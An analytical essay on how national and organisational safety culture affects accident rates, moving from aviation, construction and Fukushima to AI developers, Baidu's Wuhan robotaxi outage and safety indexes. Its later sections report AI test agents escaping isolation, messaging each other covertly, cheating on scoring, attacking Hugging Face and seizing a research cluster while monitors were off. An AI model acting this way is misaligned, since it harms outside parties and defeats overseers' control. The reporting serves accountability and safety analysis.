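The statistician Arnold Barnett measures safety by death risk per flight, the chance that a passenger who picks a flight at random will die on it. In *Cross-National Differences in Aviation Safety Records* (2010), he found that the risk in 2000–2007 was about 1 in 14 million in the traditional rich countries, 1 in 2 million in a middle group that included South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and China, and 1 in 800,000 in the remaining developing countries.

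The middle group puzzled Barnett. Some of its members were already rich, but its safety record was closer to that of the poorest countries. Its scores for power distance and individualism were also closer to theirs, and he wondered whether its culture had changed more slowly than its economy.

Barnett's *Moving Up* (2013) repeated the exercise with data from 2008 to 2012. The middle group had cut its risk to 1 in 6.6 million, while the poorest countries had made no progress. Barnett also calculated the risk per passenger, which gives more weight to large aircraft. On that measure the middle group had almost caught up with the rich countries, with 1 death in 16 million boardings compared with 1 in 18 million. The remaining gaps were small enough to be due to chance.

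Barnett's results don't prove that the two groups had become equally safe, because crashes are so rare that five years of data could easily fail to show a real difference. But the middle group's improvement is hard to reconcile with the theory that fixed national values keep accident rates high. If steep hierarchies were raising these countries' accident rates before 2008, their airlines and regulators found ways around the problem within a few years.

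### Danes and Swedes on the same building site

Construction offers a more direct comparison. In the 1990s Denmark and Sweden built the Øresund link, a bridge and tunnel between the two countries. Danes and Swedes worked alongside each other at a site in Denmark that made concrete sections for the link. Kines, who studied the project with Spangenberg and other Danish researchers, reports that per hour worked, the Danes had almost five times as many injuries that led to time off work as the Swedes. Both groups had the same types of accident.

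Power distance can't explain this result, although the two groups' shared workplace makes it look like strong evidence for national culture. Denmark's power distance score is 18 and Sweden's is 31, so Danes should be more willing to challenge an unsafe order. Kines points to more ordinary differences. The Danes had less formal training and were more often on temporary contracts. Few newcomers had entered Sweden's construction industry because the economy was weak, while Danish employers were short of workers and hired less qualified people.

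Swedish workers also lost their pay for the first day of sick leave. A Swede with a sprained wrist therefore had a reason to come to work the next day, in which case the sprain would not count as a lost-time injury. Kines estimated that all reportable injuries were reported, but full reporting would still miss injuries for which the worker took no time off.

Deaths are much harder to leave out of the statistics than other injuries, and they show a smaller gap between Denmark and Sweden. According to Nielsen, Törner and colleagues (2023) in *National culture and occupational safety*, Denmark's rate of reported injuries is twice Sweden's, but its rate of fatal injuries in construction is only 45% higher. For all industries together, *Comparing fatal occupational accidents in Denmark and Sweden 1993-2012* (2019) found a Danish death rate just 12% higher after adjusting for age, sex and industry.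 Sick pay and reporting therefore probably explain some of the fivefold gap at Øresund, but a real difference seems to remain. Törner, Nielsen and colleagues reached the same conclusion after a long research programme on the two countries' construction industries.

Nielsen and colleagues also surveyed 811 construction workers at 85 sites. Swedes gave higher ratings for cooperation, planning and long-term thinking, all of which were associated with a better safety climate or safer behaviour. The paper's title calls this national culture, but planning and cooperation on a building site are also industry habits that employers can change. Injuries fell by 25% when managers ran a safety campaign at a Danish site on the Øresund project.

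### Fukushima and the uses of culture as an excuse

In March 2011 a tsunami cut off the power that cooled the reactors at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three of them melted down. The Japanese parliament appointed an independent commission chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a professor of medicine. In his introduction to the English version of the commission's 2012 report, Kurokawa traced the disaster to the "ingrained conventions of Japanese culture", including reflexive obedience and a reluctance to question authority. He thought other Japanese people in the same positions might well have produced the same result.

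The commission's findings were much more specific. It blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the plant's owner. TEPCO and the regulators had known for years that a large tsunami could cut off the plant's power, but had not dealt with the danger. The main regulator belonged to the same ministry that promoted nuclear power.

Gerald Curtis, an American political scientist who studies Japan, replied in the Financial Times that blaming culture was a cop-out, because if culture explains what people did, nobody has to take responsibility for it. He also asked how a nation of reflexively obedient people could have written a report that attacked its authorities so fiercely.

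Curtis's argument is more convincing. The Onagawa plant, which belonged to a different Japanese company, was closer to the earthquake and shut down safely, largely because its builders had put it on higher ground. National culture can't explain the difference between the two companies, since both were Japanese. Kurokawa may still be right that deference made it easier for officials to avoid awkward questions, but officials in many countries have become too close to the industries they regulate. The finding about the regulator also led to an obvious remedy, moving the regulator out of the ministry, while the cultural explanation offers no similar remedy.

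### Wealth, regulation, organisation and culture

Wealth has the clearest link with accident rates. In Enomoto and Geisler's data, the median rate is about five times as high in the 21 poorest countries as in the 21 richest. But money prevents accidents only when it is spent on things such as newer aircraft, better radar and more hours of training, and a country can buy these for its airlines before most of its people are rich. China's average income in the data is below $5,000, yet its recorded accident rate is about half that of the United States. Some older Chinese accidents may be missing from the database, but many would have to be missing to close that gap.

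There is less evidence on regulation, because countries rarely change their regulator without changing other things too. South Korea, for example, overhauled its aviation authorities while its main airline was also making reforms. Danish and Swedish safety laws are very similar, according to *A comparison of inspection practices within the construction industry*, though enforcement may differ. In *Where safety culture meets national culture*, a study of a China Airlines crash, Li and Harris argue that regulators and governments profoundly affect the safety culture of the companies they oversee. If they are right, some of the differences in accident rates that seem to come from national culture are due to how well each state supervises its companies.

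Organisations provide the most useful evidence, because they can change while the national culture stays roughly the same. Korean Air and the Danish building site both became safer with largely the same kind of people. These improvements may not be due to reform, because managers usually start reforms after a bad spell, when accident rates tend to fall anyway. But chance is unlikely to explain the progress of Barnett's whole middle group.

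National culture probably has some effect on accident rates. Junior pilots at airlines from more hierarchical countries raise fewer hazards, and this has probably led to some deaths. Nobody has shown how many accidents national culture causes, and estimates based on national totals are too fragile to settle the question. A passenger worried about safety would learn more from how an airline trains its crews and who inspects it than from its country's power distance score.

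## How could the culture in which an AI system is built affect people in other countries?

National culture could affect foreign users of an AI system through its effect on the company that builds it. A country's attitudes and laws influence what its companies reward and what their engineers worry about. These priorities affect what a company tests, who can stop a release and which incidents it reports. Those decisions shape the system's strengths and weaknesses, which affect the people abroad who use it.

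Influence usually weakens as it passes along a chain. Suppose the chain from national attitudes to harm abroad had four links, each with a correlation of 0.5. That is stronger than the links between national culture and safety scores in European air traffic control. If influence passed only along this chain, the overall correlation would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.06. But a weak average link can still matter in a particular case, because one bad decision at a large developer can affect users in dozens of countries.

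Researchers have mostly studied the links separately, and the evidence for some is much better than for others:

| Link | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| National attitudes and institutions → company habits | Partly observed: practitioners say that laws shaped their awareness, but few studies cover Asia |
| Company habits → decisions on testing, release and reporting | Observed through interviews, mainly in Western companies |
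| Decisions → properties of the system | Partly observed: the choice of raters changes which content counts as unsafe |
| Properties of the system → harm abroad | Mostly inferred |

### From national attitudes to company habits

*Government regulation or industry self-regulation of AI* (Wilczek, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Eder, 2024) tested whether people who dislike uncertainty want strict AI laws, using a November 2019 survey of 7,855 people in ten European countries. Of those surveyed, 58% said public policy intervention was needed to make sure that companies develop AI ethically, while 18% thought the industry could deal with the issue itself.

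In countries with higher uncertainty avoidance, people worried more that they would have nobody to complain to if AI caused problems, or that it would be unclear who was responsible for, say, a self-driving car accident. People with these worries were more likely to want government regulation. But uncertainty avoidance had a significant direct link only with trust in the industry to regulate itself, not with support for regulation. Each extra point of uncertainty avoidance raised the odds of such trust by about 1.6%, so the 19-point gap between the Czech Republic and Poland would raise them by about a third.

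This result is fragile because Wilczek and colleagues adjusted for each country's type of media system, which grouped the ten countries into five pairs. Their estimate therefore depends on differences in uncertainty avoidance within pairs, and these are mostly small. Austria and Germany are five points apart, and Ireland and the United Kingdom have the same score. The study is a good reason to doubt that countries with high uncertainty avoidance automatically get strict AI laws, but it can't show what effect uncertainty avoidance does have.

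Laws have a more visible influence on the people who build AI. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of AI practitioners in companies. European practitioners were consistently more aware of "responsible AI", a term that covers work on matters such as fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. They often credited EU rules such as the GDPR, the main data protection law. Australians mentioned their government's AI ethics principles. In the United States and Britain, practitioners more often first heard about responsible AI from company policies and public debate.

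Some of the differences look more cultural. German practitioners mentioned their country's tradition of works councils, which give employees a say in how a company is run, and Norwegians mentioned a tradition of designing products with users. In several studies of Asian practitioners, technically trained staff were enthusiastic about progress and played down responsible AI. In one study comparing practitioners in China and the United States, the Americans worried that big data would worsen racial and gender inequality, while the Chinese hoped it would narrow income gaps between regions.

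Deng and colleagues treat the Chinese answers as a sign of low awareness. They may be right, but only 9 of the 161 studies included anyone from Asia. People can also hope that a technology will help poor regions without being careless with it. If researchers define awareness by concerns familiar in America, Chinese engineers will seem less aware even if they test their products just as thoroughly. Safety culture questionnaires have the same problem when used to compare countries.

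There is even less evidence on attitudes to extreme risks. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), people familiar with Chinese AI research reported widespread scepticism about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. A Chinese professor said Chinese companies just wanted to make money from applications. Several Europeans were sceptical too, and one contrasted this with Silicon Valley's mindset. The paper describes these comparisons as speculative. It is unclear which attitude is safer, because a company that doubts an intelligence explosion is possible has less reason to guard against one but also less reason to pursue one.

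Employees' values don't necessarily become company habits. For *Navigating ethical boundaries*, Di and Nishikawa (2025) interviewed 98 tech workers in China and the United States about what they do when their values conflict with how their workplace uses data and algorithms. According to the study, such conflicts are common, so a survey of engineers' values could give a misleading picture of their employer.

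### From company habits to decisions

Studies report commercial pressure much more consistently than national differences. More than 120 of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed mention that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other development. Leaders often resist this work when it would cost money or delay a launch. Some practitioners have so little time that they can check a system for bias only superficially. Startups find it even harder than large technology companies to make room for such work.

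Most of this evidence comes from Western companies, so their higher awareness does not prove that they take more care. The evidence also suggests that haste is common across the AI industry rather than specific to any one country. The studies are limited, however, because they mostly record what practitioners say. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people at work, and only two ran controlled experiments.

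National institutions can affect decisions directly by giving cautious employees a stronger argument. Practitioners often win money and staff for responsible AI by pointing to the legal risk of neglecting it. But a formal requirement isn't enough. In finance, healthcare and human resources, organisations often required fairness tests without providing systematic support or people who knew how to run them.

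A company can also test a system thoroughly and still miss harms that matter in another country. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that Western debates about fairness often focus on race and gender, while India also has divisions of caste and religion and 22 official languages. An American company's recruitment system could pass every fairness test the company had thought of and still discriminate by caste when used in India.

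### Whose judgement of safety?

Developers often ask people to rate whether an AI system's output is safe, and use the ratings to train and test models. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, studied whether the ratings depend on where raters come from. They found only eight datasets that recorded both the raters' demographics and their country. They sorted countries into cultural zones using the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of people's values.

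In six of the eight datasets, a rater's cultural zone helped to predict their safety ratings even after allowing for age, gender and, where recorded, ethnicity. The effect was small, explaining about 5% of the variation between raters on average. That average falls to only 2.7% without one dataset, where the figure was 18.5%. Raters from each culture in that dataset judged a different set of images, so differences between the raters are hard to separate from differences between the images.

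Small average differences can still change the verdict on particular items. Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four groups, according to whether their values were more traditional or secular, and whether people put more weight on survival or on self-expression. They called an item culturally sensitive if exactly one group would probably judge it unsafe. For each group they calculated *H*, the probability that most of its members would consider the item unsafe, given the votes of the raters. The score for group A is

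*S* = *H*(A) × (1 − *H*) for every other group

and an item counts as culturally sensitive if *S* is above 0.5 for one group.

One item was a comment calling the Roman Catholic Church disgusting. All five raters from countries with traditional, self-expressive values judged it unsafe, but none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did. If every level of disapproval in a group is assumed equally likely before seeing the ratings, *H* is 1 − 0.5⁶, or 0.984, for the traditional group and 0.5⁹, or 0.002, for the secular one. With only these two groups, *S* is 0.984 × 0.998, or about 0.98.

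In most of the datasets, about 10% of items were culturally sensitive, meaning that only one group objected to them. A developer who left out that group would label these items safe. Which items are mislabeled depends on which group is missing. In one dataset, raters from the United States and India judged 990 conversations with a chatbot. Of these, 107 drew objections only from raters with more traditional values, and another 23 only from raters with more secular values.

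The 10% figure falls to about 3% if *S* has to exceed 0.7. The method also accepts groups of just three raters. If two of the three raters in one group object and none of the three in another do, *S* is 0.64, which is enough to classify the item as culturally sensitive. Some of the 10% is therefore probably due to chance.

These datasets mostly concern offensive, hateful or stereotyped content. People from different cultures probably agree much more about whether a chatbot should help somebody make a biological weapon, so the results provide little evidence about catastrophic risk. The datasets also record only how people rate content, so the effect on a model trained with those ratings has to be inferred. Recruiting raters from more countries would help, and Saakyan and colleagues found that language models couldn't reliably replace them.

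### Three routes abroad

A system's safety also depends on where and how people use it. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapted a method from safety engineering that treats safety as a property of a whole system, including the people who run it. Analysts draw a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they receive, then look for harmful actions and missing feedback. One of their cases was a Dutch algorithm that warns doctors about possible sepsis in premature babies. A clinician makes the final decision, so if a hospital abroad had too few clinicians to check the warnings, the same algorithm would be more dangerous there.

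How much a foreign operator or regulator can do depends on how the system arrives:

| Route | Who can correct a fault | What the receiving country can do |
|---|---|---|
| Online service | The developer, for all users at once | Restrict the service or fine the developer |
| Open-weight model | Whoever runs each copy | Test the model and regulate local users, but not rely on a recall |
| Physical product with a local operator | The developer updates the software, and the operator can take the product out of use | Inspect it, limit where it runs and withdraw permits |

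The habits of an online service's developer affect its users every day. The developer can correct a dangerous fault everywhere within hours, but a careless update spreads just as fast. Foreign users also depend on what the developer chooses to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. According to Casper and colleagues, Microsoft concentrated on fixing the problem and never published a report on how it had happened. The fix improved the product for users, but other developers learned little from the failure.

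With an open-weight model, responsibility moves to whoever downloads it. Brian Chesky, chief executive of the American company Airbnb, said in 2025 that its customer service agent relied heavily on Qwen, an open-weight model from China's Alibaba, because it was good, fast and cheap. A company like Airbnb can add its own tests and limit what the agent is allowed to do, but another user might remove the model's safeguards. The developer may not hear about failures in either case, so it may repeat the same mistake in its next model.

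Buyers can manage these risks only if they know what they are buying, and a hospital or power company may not know which country the model inside a product comes from. *The AI Safety Paradox* (Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues, 2026) describes the opacity of AI supply chains as a structural barrier to safety. It argues that explaining a system's output to its user can't make up for secrecy about how companies made the system.

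### A driverless taxi from China in Dubai

Apollo Go, the driverless taxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, shows how the safety culture in one country might affect people in another through a physical product. It began commercial service in Dubai on 30 March 2026, according to AFPBB News' *中国IT大手百度の無人運転タクシー ドバイで商用化 海外展開を加速*. The next evening, more than 100 of its cars stopped in the road in the Chinese city of Wuhan. Police reported no injuries, but the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) described some passengers as afraid to get out because traffic was passing on both sides. Some were stuck for nearly two hours, according to local media cited in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*.

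The system's weakness seems to have been its response to a lost connection. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers and stopped where they were, following a "minimum risk" strategy. Stopping may be sensible for one faulty car on a quiet street, but it is dangerous when dozens of cars do it on a busy ring road. The emergency buttons and phones in the cars didn't bring effective help.

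FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that in September Baidu had still not published the cause of the failure or what it had changed, although it had resumed service in parts of Wuhan. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether its engineers had tested what would happen if the whole fleet lost its connection, or whether someone warned of the danger and was overruled.

Chinese authorities suspended the Wuhan service, stopped issuing new permits nationwide and barred existing operators from expanding their fleets (Smy, *China suspends robotaxi permits after mass outage*). According to The Edge Singapore, it was at least the second time an incident involving Baidu had led to a pause in permits. China resumed issuing permits in July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). A draft national standard would also require driverless cars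 to cope safely by themselves when a connection or remote assistance fails.

Chinese culture is a poor explanation for the outage, because an American company had a similar failure. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco stopped many Waymo cars. The two failures had different triggers, but both suggest that developers had paid too little attention to what happens when many cars stop at once.

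The outage happened in Wuhan, so we can only infer a danger to passengers in Dubai. The two services could still share a weakness. Baidu says it trains the fleet for global deployment with Apollo World, an AI model that simulates roads (The Express Tribune, *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*, 2026). If the simulation left out some hazard, that gap could be a common cause of accidents in several countries, a single weakness that defeats several supposedly independent safeguards.

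Dubai has its own ways to reduce the danger. Its Roads and Transport Authority (RTA) issued permits in stages. According to Ahmed's *Dubai opens first driverless taxi control centre, first permit issued*, the RTA issued a trial permit in July 2025, and tests with 50 cars began a month later. The RTA allowed trials without a safety driver only in January 2026. Baidu also opened a local control centre, which could help stranded passengers faster than staff in China.

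But local arrangements can also add to the danger. In Dubai, Uber takes bookings through its app and another company, New Horizon, manages the fleet, according to Zawya's *Baidu and Uber partner to bring Apollo Go autonomous ride-hailing to Dubai*. If a car stops on a fast road, New Horizon may have to reach it while Baidu looks for the fault and the passenger calls Uber. Unless the companies have practised this together, each could wait for another to act.

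The RTA also has a conflict of interest, which may make it hesitate to stop a service it has publicly backed. It issues the permits but is also a partner in the Uber service, and Dubai wants 25% of all trips to be autonomous by 2030. Japan's nuclear regulator had a similar conflict before Fukushima.

Before granting permits, foreign regulators could require Baidu to explain the Wuhan outage fully and show that its cars can reach a safe place without a connection. Baidu and its partners began road tests in Switzerland in June and in London in late July, before Baidu had published any explanation. Swiss and British regulators may have received one privately.

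## What do the AI agent accidents of 2026 show about the companies involved?

OpenAI has published far more about its best-known accident than Baidu has about the Wuhan outage. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. This was an accident because nobody had told the agents to attack it, although a person who did the same would probably have committed a crime. OpenAI's account is unusually useful for judging a developer's safety culture because it covers what staff noticed beforehand and what they did about it.

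### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can break into software. OpenAI runs it with some safeguards off, because testers learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses to hack. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks rarely gave up, and many looked for ways to cheat.

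Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, studied what the agents did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. They had already found answers that would have passed, but wrongly expected the scoring system to reject them.

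OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks. The technical report that OpenAI published in August describes four occasions:

| Date | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | The significance had still not reached the leaders of incident response by early July |
| 27 June | An alert led to agents moving through the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
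| 5 July | Agents had taken control of a shared internal service | Staff took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses they had found, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems | Staff began stopping the tests and linked the agents to Hugging Face the next day |

Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, it cut off the agents' access on 13 July. It announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, still unaware that its own agents were the attackers, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. By then the agents had turned back to OpenAI's network, where they gained full control of a research cluster on 19 July. OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

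OpenAI had software that scans agents' written reasoning for misbehaviour, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company had concentrated on monitoring its internal coding agents. It later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Measuring a model's full abilities can justify turning off safeguards that block hacking, but not leaving the tests unmonitored, since monitoring alone wouldn't have affected the result.

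The on-call staff had a chance to stop the agents on 27 June, but they needed a reason to stop the test and didn't think they had one. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so they now need a reason to let it continue. The company also promised clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that the old rules left some doubt.

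OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

### How independent was the investigation?

METR's investigation provides good evidence about the agents but very little about OpenAI's management. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from the last week of that period. The investigators could not examine OpenAI's own investigation, its planned remedies or the earlier incidents in training. Most public information about the late May sighting and the decision of 27 June therefore comes from OpenAI.

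The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received about 1,300 transcripts. They had planned on two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data when they pointed out gaps. METR took no payment, although it accepted about $400,000 of free computing credits for the work. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and METR stated that the text noted any other removals important to the conclusions.

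METR also acknowledged that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next accident. This affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. An investigator who depends on an invitation is still in a weaker position than the NTSB, whose findings on the Guam crash criticised both the airline and the American aviation regulator.

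### David Robinson's case against trial and error

On 3 October 2026 David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, published an essay in The Atlantic called "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had worked at the company for three and a half years, helped draft its safety framework and overseen the reports for 12 model launches.

Robinson criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, the practice of releasing systems gradually and improving the safeguards as problems appear. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this approach "guarantees periodic failures". He also wrote that the failures were growing as systems became more capable. He attributed the approach to the confidence of people who have always managed to solve problems as they arose. Mint's *‘No place to grow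 artificial minds’* reports his view that AI companies should rely more on safety experts from other fields, and that they need new science to ensure that models behave well when unobserved before they build much more capable ones.

Simple arithmetic supports the claim about periodic failures. If each launch has a 5% chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one over 12 launches is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%, and it keeps rising with every launch. But the same arithmetic applies to a careful company that launches often, so Robinson's argument depends on how bad the worst failure could be. Trial and error works only if people can recover from the errors, and he thinks an irreversible loss of control over AI would be much worse than a nuclear meltdown.

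OpenAI has argued that gradual release is a safety measure. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by thezvi, quotes the company's view that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and that gradual release gives society time to adapt. OpenAI once withheld GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse, but now considers that caution disproportionate to what the model could do.

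This argument is serious because engineers can't foresee every way in which millions of people will use a product, and a fault in a weak model does less harm than the same fault in a strong one. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* points out that the aviation and nuclear power industries, Robinson's models for AI, also learned much of what they know from disasters. But a new airliner has to pass extensive tests before it carries passengers. According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the company was moving towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

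The Hugging Face attack fits Robinson's argument only partly, because it happened during testing and the model that did most of the damage was never intended for release. Not releasing a model doesn't protect outsiders if it can attack them from inside the laboratory. The attack is better evidence of the habit behind iterative deployment, because in early July OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests two days later, before it understood what the agents had been doing.

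In reply to Robinson, OpenAI said that it doesn't let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. OpenAI had some recent evidence for this. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that the company had cancelled its latest model because testing found safety problems, stopped training its most advanced models and warned more than 100 institutions about rogue agents. These decisions cost money, so they are better evidence than a statement of values. But Robinson could reasonably reply that OpenAI made them after things had gone wrong.

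His testimony also has limits. He is one former employee who saw OpenAI mainly from its safety team. Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate* reports that he hired a public relations firm to handle the attention, though he said the decision to speak out was entirely his own. One of his more specific complaints was that his team was too busy with the next system to attempt larger changes. Researchers have found the same lack of time at many other AI companies.

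### Does the accident point to a weak safety culture?

An accident alone is rather weak evidence about a developer's safety culture. Suppose half of all developers are careful and half are careless, and that 20% of the careful ones and 40% of the careless ones have an accident in a given year. If a developer has an accident, the probability that it is careless rises from 50% to 67%, so a third of the developers condemned for having one would be careful. These numbers are invented, but nobody knows the real ones.

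The strongest sign of a weak safety culture at OpenAI is that some staff had seen warning signs before the accident. One team saw the unauthorised messages in late May, and on-call staff traced an alert to them in June, yet the leaders who handled the July incident didn't grasp their significance. OpenAI has admitted that weaknesses in escalating early warnings contributed to the attack, but it hasn't said whether anyone in the May team raised the alarm. If someone did, the problem was that others didn't listen, as in many of the cockpits that Noort and colleagues studied. If nobody did, the company needs to find out why.

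The decision of 27 June is easy to judge too harshly. Staff who stopped a test at every odd alert would finish very few tests, and judging the decision fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. This defence is weaker for 5 July, because by then agents had taken control of an internal service.

The novelty of the technology explains part of what happened. OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents going on the offensive without authorisation. Security staff who expect human intruders might well have missed the importance of agents leaving notes for one another. The agents also found previously unknown weaknesses in other companies' software. But novelty is less of an excuse for the later sightings than for the first, and a company that builds new kinds of agents should expect them to behave in new ways.

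OpenAI also described the accident as a rare combination of events. Chance surely affected which company the agents attacked and how far they got, but some of the conditions that contributed to the accident were common. About 22% of the test's tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, so agents were bound to get stuck often. According to The Decoder (2026), METR has documented dozens of other incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies, so this one is hard to dismiss as a freak event.

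The evidence for commercial pressure is more circumstantial. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups while preparing for a stock market listing. The company may have had good reasons to spread this work around, and the change can't have caused the attack because it came afterwards. Nobody has shown that a deadline led OpenAI to resume testing on 7 July. Pressure and culture are also hard to separate, because a company's safety culture determines how far its staff give way to a deadline.

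These facts suggest that safety culture was weak in at least part of OpenAI's research operation in the summer of 2026. They are weaker evidence about its products. OpenAI found that agents on the same test were more than 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. The company seems to have protected its customers better than it protected outsiders from its experiments. Airlines can also be uneven in this way, as the differences between KLM's divisions showed.

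### Anthropic, Google and the idea of American caution

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic to be more careful, but the company has reported incidents in which its agents, like OpenAI's, escaped their isolated environments to cheat on tasks. Configuration errors also disabled some of its safety mechanisms, according to ynet's *עוד בכיר נוטש את OpenAI ומזהיר*. If a company founded to be more careful has similar accidents, part of the cause probably lies in the technology or in how the whole industry tests it.

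Anthropic has internal critics too. Jacob Coxon, one of its researchers, resigned in September with a prediction about human extinction similar to that of Geoffrey Irving, the former chief scientist of Britain's AI Safety Institute, who put the probability at around 50%. Such a forecast is mainly about where AI is heading, so it is weaker evidence about Anthropic's habits than Robinson's description of how his own team worked.

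Playtech cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google's Gemini model compromised three companies in the spring of 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American, so a foreign government would be unwise to assume that an American system comes from a cautious developer.

American AI leaders don't agree about caution either. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing the development of the most capable models, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called Amodei's concerns a distraction, but also said that laboratories should be shut down if their experiments had become unsafe. After talks at the White House, six companies, including all three developers, promised to police themselves. None of this proves that American developers are less careful than those elsewhere, partly because a list of known accidents makes countries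 whose companies disclose little look safer.

### Why more reports can be a good sign

Suppose agents escape from company A's tests 20 times in a year, and it publishes 15 of the cases. They escape from company B's tests 60 times, and it publishes 5. B has three times as many escapes as A, but anyone who counts only published reports will think it is three times as safe. Company A also has more chances to learn, because it notices most of its failures while they are still small. European air traffic providers treat a rise in incident reports as a possible sign of progress for the same reason.

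A company that reports many accidents may also be having many accidents. It helps to know who found each problem and whether the company could have kept it quiet. OpenAI deserves only modest credit for disclosing the Hugging Face attack, because the victim had announced the break-in five days earlier and was already investigating. It deserves more credit for publishing the late May sighting and the decision of 27 June, which embarrassed the company and would have been hard for outsiders to discover.

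Staff also have to feel safe reporting problems. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers shortly before Robinson's essay appeared, alleging that they had mishandled sensitive information. The allegation may be justified, and TechCrunch reported no connection between the dismissals and Robinson's resignation. But colleagues who believe the three were punished for raising concerns may not raise their own.

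Lawmakers could require companies to report accidents instead of relying on their goodwill, but they would have to define the duty carefully. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the Hugging Face attack as an example of the danger. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains that the bill would require developers to report certain serious events only if they happened outside structured testing. The attack happened during a structured test, so OpenAI probably wouldn't have had to report it.

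## How have the safety cultures of AI developers been assessed?

The Hugging Face attack forced OpenAI to publish details that companies normally keep private. Without an accident, outsiders have to judge a developer mostly by the documents it chooses to publish. Two main assessments do this. One gives companies letter grades for their overall safety work, and the other scores the text of their safety frameworks.

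### Letter grades for nine companies

The *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies on safety. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June, mainly from company documents, research papers, safety tests and journalism, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best, deciding for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute converted the grades to points (4.0 for an A, 2.0 for a C and 0 for an F), averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the six domains.

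The table also gives the overall grades from the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which came out in December:

| Company | Country | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Governance, July 2026 | Current harms, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | B | B- |
| OpenAI | US | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | US and UK | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | C- | C |
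| Meta | US | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | China | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | D- | C- |
| xAI | US | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | not included | F (0.33) | F | F |

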